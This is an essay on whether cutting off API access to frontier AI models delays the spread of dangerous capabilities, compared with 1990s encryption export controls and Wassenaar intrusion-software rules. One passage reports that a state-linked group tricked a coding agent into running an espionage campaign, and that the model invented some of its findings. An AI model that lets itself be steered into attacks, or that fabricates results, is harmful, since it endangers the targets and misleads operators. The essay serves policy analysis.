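# Can revoking API access stop the spread of dangerous AI capabilities?

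## What cutting off API access does, and how to judge it

Most of the strongest AI models run on computers that their developers own or rent. Outsiders reach such a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets users and programs send requests and receive answers. Every answer comes from the provider's machines, so the provider can stop answering. Revocation means withdrawing access from users who had it, or denying it to users who could have had it, by company decision or government order. AI companies had already barred users in China before June 2026, when the US government told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its Claude models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that legal commentators saw this as the first use of export controls against access to a running model.

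The security argument for such cutoffs is nonproliferation, which means preventing or delaying the spread of a dangerous capability to more actors. The strength of that argument depends on what users lose when their access ends and what alternatives they have.

### What the user gets and what stays on the server

A trained model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. With a hosted model, only the provider (or a cloud company working for it) has them. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a sketch of research on encrypting this process, describes how a request is handled. An API server converts the user's prompt into tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. An inference server, the only machine that needs the weights, runs the model on specialised chips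 and generates the answer token by token. The answer goes back through the API server to the user, who never receives the weights.

The user also doesn't see everything the model writes. Current models reason at length before they answer, and Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* says that customers get at most a summary of that reasoning, written by a different model. The newest Claude models return no reasoning text by default. Providers have a reason to withhold it, because training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (distillation) can transfer some of its abilities. *SpliTEE* (2026), a paper on private use of hosted models, assumes that hosting keeps the weights from the user, but it excludes attacks in which a user works out a model's parameters from many prompts and answers.

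An open-weight model is one whose weights its developer publishes for anyone to download, run and modify. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes access as a spectrum with one sharp break, where the weights become public. Once they are public, the developer can no longer update safety filters, watch for misuse, revoke access or shut the system down for copies other people hold. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written. People who download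 a model can also switch off the filters around it and retrain it until it stops refusing harmful requests. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that their requests pass through no central point, so the developer cannot see what they do with the model.

People who have a model's weights may still be unable to run it themselves. The largest open models need dozens of specialised chips, so many people will use them through a hosting company. But users can choose the company, and a government can cut them off only if that company is within its jurisdiction.

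Before the bans, Shevlane (2022) proposed in *Structured Access* that developers let people use a system without handing it over, so that the safe uses spread and the dangerous ones do not. Revocation is the crudest form of this, since it removes the safe uses too. It also differs from classic export controls. Woodward and Rogoyski contrast the Cold War controls, which restricted machines and blueprints, with the June 2026 order, which restricted a running service. They describe the change as one from controlling things to controlling relationships.

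### Stopping use, stopping copying, buying time

Arguments about revocation often slide between three different aims, and a cutoff can succeed at one while failing at another.

The narrowest aim of revoking access is to stop someone from using the model itself. A hacking group that cannot send requests cannot use that model against a power company's software. This works only to the extent that the provider knows who is sending the requests, and providers often know little about that. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that nationality rules are hard to enforce account by account.

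A cutoff might also stop a rival laboratory from copying the model's abilities by training on its outputs. In *Preserved thinking*, an explanation of changes to its API, Anthropic warns that models trained this way can gain abilities they would otherwise lack without inheriting the safeguards against cyberattacks and weapons development. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping copyists, but the safety concern is valid regardless, because safeguards on the original don't restrain the copy. Revocation blocks access only to future outputs, so a laboratory keeps whatever it collected before the cutoff.

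Buying time is the most modest of the three aims, and probably the most defensible. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time, from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack the power grid. Frontier models get more expensive to build with each generation, while a fixed level of capability gets steadily cheaper to reach once somebody has reached it. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to worry about anyone with a large enough plot of land. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms alone halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so after two years it takes an eighth as much.

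Misuse requires a fixed level of capability. Toner concludes that trying to keep such a capability out of malicious hands indefinitely, as Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had proposed, would be ineffective and oppressive. She recommends treating the time between the first model with a dangerous ability and that ability's general spread as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders know what is coming and can prepare. She supports limited measures to lengthen the buffer, but concedes that it may turn out too short, or the defensive work too hard.

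Delaying the spread of dangerous capabilities has little value unless defenders use the time, so two months of hard work on patching is worth much more than five months with none. Anthropic and OpenAI both give selected defenders early or privileged access to models with strong hacking skills, so that they can find and repair flaws in their own software first. But Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, finds that neither company has a concrete plan for turning that access into better defences at the organisations that need them most.

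### The capabilities and the excluded

The capability most often at issue is finding and exploiting flaws in software. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had tricked its coding agent into running an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the model did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few intrusions succeeded, and the model invented some of its findings, which the operators had to check by hand. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that within eighteen months the best public models had gone from almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. Defenders use the same capability to find flaws and fix them, so a cutoff that includes allied defenders can also do harm.

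Zhang notes that nearly all the safety policies that leading AI companies have published set alarm thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as for hacking. In February 2026, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

A ban on foreign access affects several groups with different needs. Laboratories in rival states want to build the abilities into their own models permanently. State hackers may need a model only for the length of an operation, and they have the money and patience to get past an account check. Criminals want something cheap that works. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that organised crime will be the main user of frontier models, given the skill and infrastructure required, but they see lone operators already using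 less capable models to scale up conventional attacks. Ordinary foreign users, such as banks, programmers and hospital IT departments, threaten no one and have the least reason to break the rules, so a ban is likely to restrict them more than the people it is meant for.

### Measuring the delay

After a cutoff, an excluded actor takes the fastest route left. It can evade the ban, for instance through a false account or a reseller, an intermediary that passes on requests for users the provider does not serve. It can copy the model by distillation, wait until someone publishes an open-weight equivalent, or build its own. The delay is the extra time it needs, because of the control, to obtain an equivalent capability, and that equals the time the fastest open route takes:

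delay = min(evasion, distillation, open weights, own development)

In an invented example, evading the cutoff takes an actor 0.1 months (about three days), distillation takes 5 months, an open-weight equivalent arrives after 6, and the actor's own development takes 12.

| Routes closed (invented example) | Fastest route left | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | Evasion | 0.1 |
| Evasion | Distillation | 5 |
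| Evasion and distillation | Open weights | 6 |
| Evasion, distillation and open weights | Own development | 12 |

Stopping evasion adds 4.9 months to the delay. Stopping distillation as well may take just as much work, and it adds one more month. The order matters because a government that stops all distillation but not evasion gets a delay of three days, the same as if it had done nothing. Revocation cannot extend the delay from 6 months to 12, because that would require developers in other countries to keep their weights private.

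The numbers differ between actors. A criminal gang is very unlikely to train a large model, so its figure for that route is effectively infinite and it depends on evasion or open weights. A well-funded laboratory can use all four routes. Some states can also steal the weights, and closing the API does not affect a thief who already has them. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks corporate security is unlikely to withstand well-resourced state attackers.

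Evasion only lets an actor use the model, and the provider can withdraw access again if it discovers the account. The other three routes give the actor a model of its own. The invented actor therefore has two delays rather than one, 0.1 months until it can use the model and 5 months until it has its own equivalent. The first delay matters most to a hacking team with a week's work to do, and the second to a laboratory that wants a lasting capability. Evasion helps the laboratory too, because it can train its own model on outputs obtained through a false account.

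The other complication is that the routes are not independent. If open-weight developers learn from hosted models, then the 6 months in the example already reflect the help they get from distillation. Suppose they would need 9 months without it. Closing distillation would then raise the delay from 5 months to 9, and a measure that looked nearly worthless would become the second most valuable one available. Estimating this effect requires evidence on how much open-weight releases owe to distillation, because the separate times don't show it.

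### Four questions, and the problem of other suppliers

To compare past and present controls, one can ask the same four questions about each. The first is whether those excluded got the capability anyway. The second is how much later they got it than they would have without the control. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that restrictions on models may eventually fail, but they insist on the second question because a control that "fails slowly" still has effects, good or bad, in the meantime.

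The third question is what the side that imposed the control lost by doing so. Sales are the obvious loss, and a less obvious one is the ability to monitor use. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who observed that a state at the hub of a network can either cut others off or watch what passes through, and that these two options conflict. Anthropic could detect the 2025 espionage campaign because the attackers were using its product. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, the company would have had no traffic to examine.

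The last question is how allies that depended on the service responded. A country that has lost a service, or has seen that it could, has a motive to pay for a substitute, and an ally's substitute may later be for sale to others.

That bears on the oldest weakness of export controls, foreign availability, which means that comparable goods exist outside the controlling country. If a buyer can get the same thing elsewhere, the seller loses a customer and the buyer is barely affected. By the yardstick, if a comparable foreign model is already available, the delay is close to zero, however well the ban itself works. Controls work better when there are few suppliers and they agree with one another. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* draws a comparison with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international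 inspectorate and decades of diplomacy, at enormous cost, but governments could at least partly enforce it because the weapons depend on a physical bottleneck such as enriched uranium.

Frontier AI meets half of that condition, because its suppliers are few but they are rivals. By the figures Woodward and Rogoyski cite, the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for developing and running frontier models, and all fifty of the top-ranked models come from those two countries. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), which is mainly about chips, warns that when countries act alone, circumvention tends to happen in the gaps between their jurisdictions, and recommends that allies run their controls jointly. Allied agreement would still leave out China, where several developers publish their weights. A foreign company that hosts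 its model might later join a common control and close its API too, but no agreement can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

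## US controls on exporting encryption, 1991–2000

In the 1990s the US government used export licences to slow the spread of strong encryption, the software and hardware that scramble a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study ordered by Congress, attributes two purposes to the policy. It was meant to delay the spread and use of strong encryption around the world, and to let the government see and influence what American companies were building, since they had to submit products for approval before exporting them. Senior intelligence officials already expected their ability to read foreign messages to decline in the long run and wanted to delay that decline, so the controls should be judged by how much time they gained and against whom.

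### Encryption as a munition

For decades after the Second World War, nearly all buyers of encryption equipment were governments, as Diffie and Landau explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000). The State Department therefore kept all of it on the Munitions List, next to weapons. A munitions licence covered one product and one named customer, and took weeks or months to get. Dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, went through the Commerce Department instead. Unlike the State Department, Commerce had to consider whether comparable goods were available abroad.

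Encryption spread beyond the military in the 1970s. In 1977 the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which uses a 56-bit key, for its own unclassified data. At about the same time, academics published public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over an open line. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, first tried to restrain the research. One of its employees warned an engineers' institute that a conference talk by Stanford researchers might break export law. Stanford consulted its lawyers and the talk went ahead, according to the National Research Council. The NSA also wanted legal powers over publication but got only a scheme for authors to submit papers voluntarily. Products proved much easier to control than papers, and the government used export law to control them.

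By 1999, US law counted releasing encryption technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, as Denning and Baugh's *Easy Guide to Encryption Export Controls* (1999) explains. Lawyers call this a deemed export because the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models also covered foreign nationals living in the United States.

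### What the key-length limit meant

In 1992 the government let mass-market programs move to the Commerce Department's faster, easier export regime if they used one of two approved ciphers, RC2 or RC4, with a key of at most 40 bits. Both ciphers belonged to RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Diffie and Landau describe the arrangement as a deal with RSA, while the National Research Council attributes it to an agreement with a trade group, the Software Publishers Association. The Council's committee could find no analysis behind the 40-bit limit and suspected a political compromise.

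Users also had to be unable to alter the encryption, and the public-key step that exchanges the message key could use at most 512 bits. There were exceptions for banks, which could buy encryption of any strength for financial transactions, and for American-controlled companies abroad, which could usually get a licence for encryption stronger than 40 bits.

A key of n bits is a string of n ones and zeros, so there are 2^n possible keys. If a cipher has no other weakness, an attacker has to try them one by one (a "brute-force" attack), and on average finds the right one halfway through. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values and a 56-bit key about 72,000 trillion:

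2^56 / 2^40 = 2^16 = 65,536

Sixteen extra bits therefore make the attacker's work 65,536 times as long, while the user barely notices the difference.

From 1995, volunteers and students broke these keys in public to discredit the limit. Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* lists their times and speeds. In January 1997 RSA set a series of prize challenges, and Goldberg announced in *Last nail for US crypto export policy* (1997) that he had solved the 40-bit one the same day with idle machines at Berkeley. That year the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil-liberties group, began work on a machine designed to break keys, to find out how easily and cheaply someone could build one (EFF, 1999). Its custom chips had more than 37,000 search units in total, according to Rambus' *des key search*.

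| Date | Key | Equipment | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 1995 | 40-bit RC4 | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers in France | 8 days | National Research Council |
| August 1995 | 40-bit RC4 | About 200 volunteers | 32 hours | Clayton |
| January 1996 | 40-bit RC4 | One $83,000 graphics computer | 8 days | National Research Council |
| January 1997 | 40-bit challenge cipher | About 250 idle workstations | 3.5 hours | Goldberg |
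| Early 1997 | 48-bit RC5 | Up to 5,000 machines at once | 13 days | Clayton |
| 1997 | 56-bit DES | Up to 14,000 machines in a day | About 90 days | Clayton |
| Early 1998 | 56-bit DES | Tens of thousands of machines | 39 days | EFF |
| July 1998 | 56-bit DES | EFF's machine, built for under $250,000 | 56 hours | EFF |
| January 1999 | 56-bit DES | EFF's machine and a volunteer network | About 22 hours | Clayton |

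Goldberg's workstations tried 100 billion keys an hour, so they could have tried every 40-bit key in 11 hours, but would have needed 82 years to try every 56-bit key. EFF's machine tried about 89 billion keys a second, enough to try every 40-bit key in 12 seconds and every 56-bit key in just over nine days. It found a 56-bit key in only 56 hours in July 1998 because the right key turned up in the first quarter of the search. Trying every 128-bit key would have taken it about 10^20 years.

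These were amateur efforts, and well-funded governments had probably been quicker. In 1977, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had published a design for a $20 million machine that would find one DES key a day. A product that met the 40-bit limit therefore gave its foreign buyer little protection from any serious attacker. This was roughly what the NSA wanted, but criminals and commercial spies could also exploit the weak encryption.

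### How strong encryption left the country

The best-known leak began in June 1991, when somebody posted an encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) to Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups. Philip Zimmermann, who wrote it, had no previous experience in cryptography. He combined well-known published methods and used keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years over the posting. Exporting such software without a licence carried a maximum sentence of 51 months in prison, Charles Arthur reported in the *Independent*.

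Zimmermann said throughout that he had not put PGP on the Internet himself, according to the IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). His lawyer said that he "gave it to friends" and wanted people to pass it around, according to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 and notified Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois, in a letter that he published in *News Release* (1996). They gave no reason and stressed that the law had not changed. By then anyone with an Internet connection and some patience could get PGP, and the controls had caused those people almost no delay since 1991.

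PGP also left the US in print. MIT Press published its source code (the text that programmers write and computers translate into a working program) as a book, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. Hortmann (1995), in *new source of PGP sourcecode*, describes rebuilding the program from the book at the University of Bremen. The foreword warned that the book might not be exportable, but Hortmann observed that international distributors ignored this and any bookshop could order it. Activists later did the same with a newer version, taking 12 printed volumes containing 6,000 pages of code to Norway and scanning them there (The Irish Times, *Publish and be scanned*).

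By then the regulations exempted printed source code, as a notice from Zimmermann's company in the OpenBSD Handbook pointed out. The government would not claim the power to license books, which the First Amendment protects, but it continued to control the same text in electronic form. EFF published the design of its DES machine only on paper because putting it on the Internet might have been a crime.

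Daniel Bernstein, who had been a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged that distinction in court. He wanted to publish the code of a new encryption algorithm electronically, and argued that requiring a licence first was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. Diffie and Landau record that he won in the federal district court in 1996 and again before three judges of the Ninth Circuit appeals court in 1999. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never happened, because the government changed its regulations and asked the court to declare the case moot. The litigation therefore left no binding appeals ruling that encryption code is protected speech, but the risk of losing in the Supreme Court gave the government a reason to relax the controls first.

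### Development moves abroad

The National Research Council lists several seemingly legal ways for companies to get around the controls. An American company could sell a program without encryption to a foreign partner, who would add the encryption and resell it. It could also work with an independent foreign team that used only publicly available knowledge. RSA announced a partnership with the Chinese government to fund encryption work by Chinese scientists. In 1999 RSA opened a subsidiary in Brisbane around two Australian programmers, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, who had already written a widely used free encryption library outside the United States. The subsidiary could sell strong encryption to customers that RSA could not supply from California.

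Foreign companies also made encryption products without an American parent company. In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999), Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries in the previous count, in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers that the survey classed as strong, such as Triple DES, which applies DES repeatedly with more than one key. Britain made the most products, followed by Germany and Canada.

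Some of these products existed because of the controls. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold WebSecure to customers whose American browsers had only 40-bit encryption. WebSecure sent their web traffic through a separate program with 128-bit encryption. A German company, Brokat, entered Internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in an exported Netscape or Microsoft browser. A US government advisory committee quoted by Hoffman and colleagues put Brokat's share of the European Internet banking market at 50 per cent. By then encryption made up a tenth or less of Brokat's revenue, so American companies had lost sales of banking software as well as encryption.

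The count should be treated with some caution, because Americans for Computer Privacy, a group opposed to the controls, paid for part of the survey, and two of its five authors worked for an American security company. The number of products is also weak evidence of how many people used them or how well they worked. When the National Research Council's committee examined brochures from an earlier stage of the same survey, it found a British product that accepted one-character keys and an Israeli one that allowed a key of length zero. But the committee had no reason to think that comparable American products were better on average, and Hoffman and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 1999 after their laboratory had bought or downloaded many of the foreign products. The survey is still good evidence that foreign companies and governments could buy strong encryption if they wanted it.

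### The government gives way

The National Research Council's committee, most of whose members had security clearances, recommended relaxing the controls without ending them. It wanted companies to be able to export 56-bit DES easily, with the limit rising as computers improved. The committee said the remaining controls would "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adjust.

Later in 1996 the Clinton administration gave the Commerce Department authority over most encryption exports. State Department staff moved to Commerce to continue the work, so critics expected little to change. For 1997 and 1998, companies could export 56-bit products quite freely if they promised to develop "key recovery", a way for the government to obtain the key to a message. In September 1998 the administration loosened controls on 56-bit exports more generally, a change Diffie and Landau call "too little, too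 late". EFF had broken the 56-bit DES cipher in 56 hours two months before, and customers now expected 128 bits.

The administration also tried to get other countries to adopt similar controls. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group that coordinates export controls, agreed to lift controls on mass-market encryption with keys of up to 64 bits. American officials counted this as a success because it implied that longer keys would be controlled, but each member still applied the agreement at its own discretion. Then evidence emerged that a US-led interception network called Echelon monitored commercial communications in Europe. Governments that had disagreed about encryption, from Denmark, which had no controls, to France, which had strict ones, now agreed that they needed it to protect against American eavesdropping.

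A bill to relax the controls passed five House committees in 1999. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, neither it nor a weaker Senate bill went any further because the administration acted first. On 14 January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS) issued rules under which key length was no longer a major factor in export decisions. A company could export a retail product of any strength after a single government review, supposed to take no more than 30 days. The remaining controls were review before sale, reports after export, and a licensing process for strong encryption going to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern, according to the bureau's *2001 Foreign Policy Report*. In June 2000 the European Union ended controls on trade among its members and with close partners, and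 the United States announced a similar change within weeks.

### The case that the controls worked

PGP users and foreign banks went looking for strong encryption, but most people used whatever came with their browser or operating system, where the controls had a large effect.

According to the National Research Council, American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales, and few foreign companies sold ordinary software with encryption built in. In January 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA reported that they had found no general-purpose software with built-in encryption from a foreign maker. The council said separate encryption programs were no real substitute, because they took extra effort to use and companies preferred software from an established vendor that would support it.

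Netscape's browser provides a rough estimate of the delay. By February 1996, the boxed version sold in the United States and Canada used 128-bit encryption by default, while the version anyone could download used 40-bit encryption. Foreign retail customers generally had to wait until January 2000 for the stronger version. Apart from exceptions such as banking, the delay was therefore about four years for those who didn't get around the controls. It would be longer if companies would have built strong encryption into their software sooner without the controls.

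Four years mattered to the NSA because it intercepts messages in bulk. Diffie and Landau point out that interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select or discard a message. When almost nobody encrypts, encryption itself marks a message as interesting. If even a few per cent of the world's traffic had been encrypted with 40-bit keys, sorting it would have become very difficult, although the NSA could have broken any single message. So the policy could succeed without keeping PGP from any particular person, as long as encryption stayed rare. Diffie and Landau opposed the controls but call them "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of encryption, and judge that the policy worked for forty of its fifty years.

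It is less clear how much of the delay the controls caused. The National Research Council's committee noted that few Americans used encryption either, although US law did not restrict its use at home. Lack of interest may therefore explain much of the delay. But the controls also weakened the encryption sold in the United States, because supporting two versions of a product was expensive and companies often sold the exportable one everywhere. Most American Netscape users had the 40-bit version because it was easier to download, and Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module. American use in the 1990s therefore does not show how fast encryption would have spread without export controls. The committee called the controls' effect "nontrivial", which seems fair. The value of the intelligence gained is secret, so outsiders cannot weigh it against the controls' drawbacks.

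Some of those harms were visible at the time. A multinational company told the committee that intruders had broken into its customer support offices in China and apparently copied computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but the export rules had made it hard for the company to use encryption there because a Chinese company owned the site. Most sites that distributed Kerberos, a program for checking users' identities, removed all its encryption code for fear of breaking the rules. This also crippled the identity checks, which the government had never meant to restrict.

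### The bill that arrived in 2015

The largest known technical harm from the export controls appeared fifteen years after the rules changed. Browsers and web servers of the 1990s had to be able to fall back on "export-grade" encryption when one side of a connection had nothing better. Many programmers left these modes in place after 2000, assuming modern software would never select them.

In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a server altered their opening messages so that the server offered an export-grade RSA key of 512 bits, the old export limit for key exchange. A bug made many browsers accept the weak key even though they had not asked for it. The attacker could then work out the server's private key and read or change the traffic. In 1999, by Clayton's figures, breaking one 512-bit RSA key took 292 computers and a Cray supercomputer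 several months. In 2015 it took a few hours on rented computers and cost about $100.

Logjam, which researchers published two months later, used the same kind of downgrade against a different method of exchanging keys, Diffie-Hellman. The security of Diffie-Hellman depends on a large prime number, and most of the vulnerable servers shared one 512-bit prime. After a week of computing on that prime, an attacker who could get between a user and a site could break each connection in about a minute. This exposed about 7 per cent of the secure sites among the million most popular on the web. American sites and users were vulnerable too.

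### A program anyone could copy, and a service nobody can

The copy of PGP that activists scanned in Norway worked as well as the original. That one copy was enough to supply the world, and nobody could have switched it off. The National Research Council concluded that export controls could slow the spread of products but could not contain knowledge. Users of a hosted model have no copy to pass on, and its provider can disable it. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how Anthropic disabled two models for everybody at short notice in June 2026. Open-weight models are closer to PGP because users can copy them.

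Building a substitute for US encryption software in the 1990s was also much easier than building a substitute for a leading AI model is now. Zimmermann wrote PGP from published methods, and small companies in dozens of countries did similar work. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of training a leading AI model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. On both counts, revoking API access has better prospects than the encryption controls had.

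The third difference is less favourable for revocation. The NSA benefited when millions of ordinary people abroad did not bother to encrypt, so export controls were useful even if they worked only on those people. Revocation has to stop hacking groups and weapons programmes, which are determined users, and in the 1990s such users got strong encryption despite the controls.

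## Export controls on intrusion software since 2013

In December 2013, a group of governments agreed to control exports of software for breaking into computers and phones. Scher considers this the closest precedent for multilateral export controls on a category of software, although the same group had already set limits in 1998 on encryption, which is mainly a defensive tool. Intrusion software is also the closest earlier parallel to the hacking abilities of current AI models.

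### The Wassenaar Arrangement and its 2013 entries

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states, up from 41 in 2013, most of them Western. Members keep common lists of weapons and dual-use goods and revise them every year. According to BIS in the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), a change needs consensus at the December plenary meeting, and each government is then supposed to put it into effect at home.

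The Wassenaar Arrangement is not legally binding, as the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* points out. Each member writes the control lists into its own law, interprets the wording and decides which licences to grant, so one government may readily approve a sale that another refuses. Israel, home to several of the best-known spyware companies, is not a member and licenses exports under its own law.

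According to Covington's *Wassenaar cyber-surveillance controls and US exceptionalism* (2018), France and Britain proposed the 2013 entries after campaigners complained that repressive governments were eavesdropping on dissidents and reporters. The drafters had particular products in mind, including FinFisher, which its parent company marketed to secret police agencies as a way to install spyware through weaknesses in software updates, according to the legal site Just Security.

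The entries define intrusion software as software "specially designed or modified to avoid detection" by monitoring tools such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. The software must also extract or change data, or redirect a running program to carry out instructions from outside.

Wassenaar controlled the systems that create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, such as the control console a police agency buys. It also controlled the "technology" for developing intrusion software, which in export law means know-how. It did not control the software itself, since that would have made anyone who carried an infected laptop across a border an exporter. The digital-rights group Access Now defended the entries in 2015, arguing that people had misunderstood them because they were separate from the definition of intrusion software. That was a fair answer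 to people who thought every program fitting the definition needed a licence, but a weaker one on know-how, because the technology entry applied directly to knowledge of how to build such a program.

### How the wording reached defenders

Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a hospital pump made by a German company. To prove that the flaw is serious, she writes a short program that gets past the pump's protections and makes the pump run a harmless command. Her program fits the definition of intrusion software. She emails the company an explanation of how the program works, hoping it will fix the pump before anyone else learns of the flaw.

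The rule that BIS proposed in May 2015 could have required an export licence for that email. BIS counted "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers" as controlled technology, and wanted a licence for every destination except Canada. She could have needed another licence to explain the flaw to an Indian colleague in her own office, as a deemed export. BIS might have refused both, because it intended to presume denial for anything that had or supported a "zero-day" capability, meaning the ability to exploit a flaw the maker doesn't yet know about. But US export rules do not cover published information, so she could have published the pump's flaw for anyone to read, including criminals, without the licence she could have needed to tell only the manufacturer.

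The proposal also covered penetration-testing products, which companies use to find weak points in their own networks by attacking them. BIS promised favourable treatment for some recipients, such as most foreign subsidiaries of American companies and the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. BIS could require applicants to hand over source code. It also asked the public whether the rule would harm legitimate vulnerability research.

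BIS received almost 300 comments and summarised them six years later in the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many commenters said the entries were too broad and described the intended products inaccurately. They objected to the licensing burden on ordinary security work and warned that the control on know-how could cripple research.

The computer scientist Sergey Bratus went further in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (2015), arguing that the drafters had tried to describe a technical capability without reference to anyone's intent. He wrote that this approach works for other controlled goods but fails for software. The pump example supports him, because the researcher's program and a burglar's could be identical line for line, and no technical description can separate them.

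### From the 2015 proposal to the 2021 rule

BIS dropped the proposal, and the United States returned to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate the text. In December 2017 the members published three changes. The first narrowed the entries on systems and software to "command and control", which is closer to what a spyware operator does. The second excluded products that only deliver basic software updates. The third, which mattered most to researchers, exempted know-how exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response, so the email to the German company no longer needed a licence.

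The United States issued a rule adopting the revised entries in October 2021 and put it into effect on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. Before then, BIS already controlled many of these products because they contained encryption. The new rule included a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets exporters skip the licence application in most cases.

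| Recipient or purpose | Can the exporter use ACE? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in the most heavily sanctioned countries, such as Iran and North Korea | No |
| A government body in a country of concern | No, with narrow exceptions for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
| A private user in a country of national security concern or under a US arms embargo | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, or if the user belongs to a favoured class |
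| Most other users | Yes |
| Any user, if the exporter has reason to know that the item will be used on a system without its owner's permission | No |

The rule in the bottom row takes account of intent, which the 2013 definition had left out. It still starts from a technical description, but who is receiving the item and what they will do with it now decide most cases. This protects defenders but makes the rule more complex. The law firm DLA Piper called the exception "highly fact-specific" and thought it would help with only a narrow set of exports (*BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2021). BIS expected the whole rule to have minimal impact because its scope was limited. If BIS was right, the rule spared researchers but can't have done much to limit the spyware trade either.

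### Hacking Team loses its licence

Italy applied the controls to one of their intended targets, Hacking Team. The Italian company, founded in 2003, sold spyware called Remote Control System to governments, reportedly including those of Ecuador, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. In 2015 somebody leaked the company's internal data, and in 2016 Italy revoked its general export licence, which covered many sales at once. Hacking Team then had to seek approval for individual exports.

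The company survived. The Atlantic Council reports that it may have spun off a firm called Grey Heron in 2017 and 2018, and that the Swiss investor InTheCyber Group then bought the company and renamed it Memento Labs in 2019. The spyware was renamed Dante in 2022. By January 2023, according to a trade newsletter that the Atlantic Council cites, Memento was trying to get back into the United Arab Emirates through a local distributor.

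Hacking Team had used intermediaries long before losing the licence. From as early as 2012, another Italian company, RCS Lab, helped sell Hacking Team's products to government agencies in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkmenistan. RCS Lab later sold its own spyware.

### The United States lists NSO Group

NSO Group, founded in Israel in 2010, makes Pegasus, which can take over a phone without its owner clicking on anything. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and another Israeli vendor, Candiru, on its Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send American goods, software or technology to a company on the list. A listing therefore restricts what a spyware company can buy, unlike Wassenaar controls, which apply to its exports.

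Pegasus remained in use after the listing. DAWN, a human-rights organisation, cites an investigation that found Pegasus was used to target at least 35 journalists, activists and lawyers in Jordan between 2019 and 2023, though that period began two years before the listing. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that US officials had disclosed Pegasus infections on the phones of at least 50 American government employees. In June 2026 WhatsApp said it had blocked a new campaign linked to NSO that breached a court order from the year before. Jungco (2026), in *Meta*, puts the number of targets at fewer than ten, mainly in Jordan and Lebanon. Spyware customers choose their targets one by one, so a small number isn't evidence that NSO's business has shrunk.

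American investors have taken over NSO, heise reports in *US investors take over spyware manufacturer NSO Group*. The Entity List covers only foreign companies, so according to Tech Policy Press, NSO could make its listing redundant by moving to the United States, the country that imposed it.

### New names, new owners, new countries

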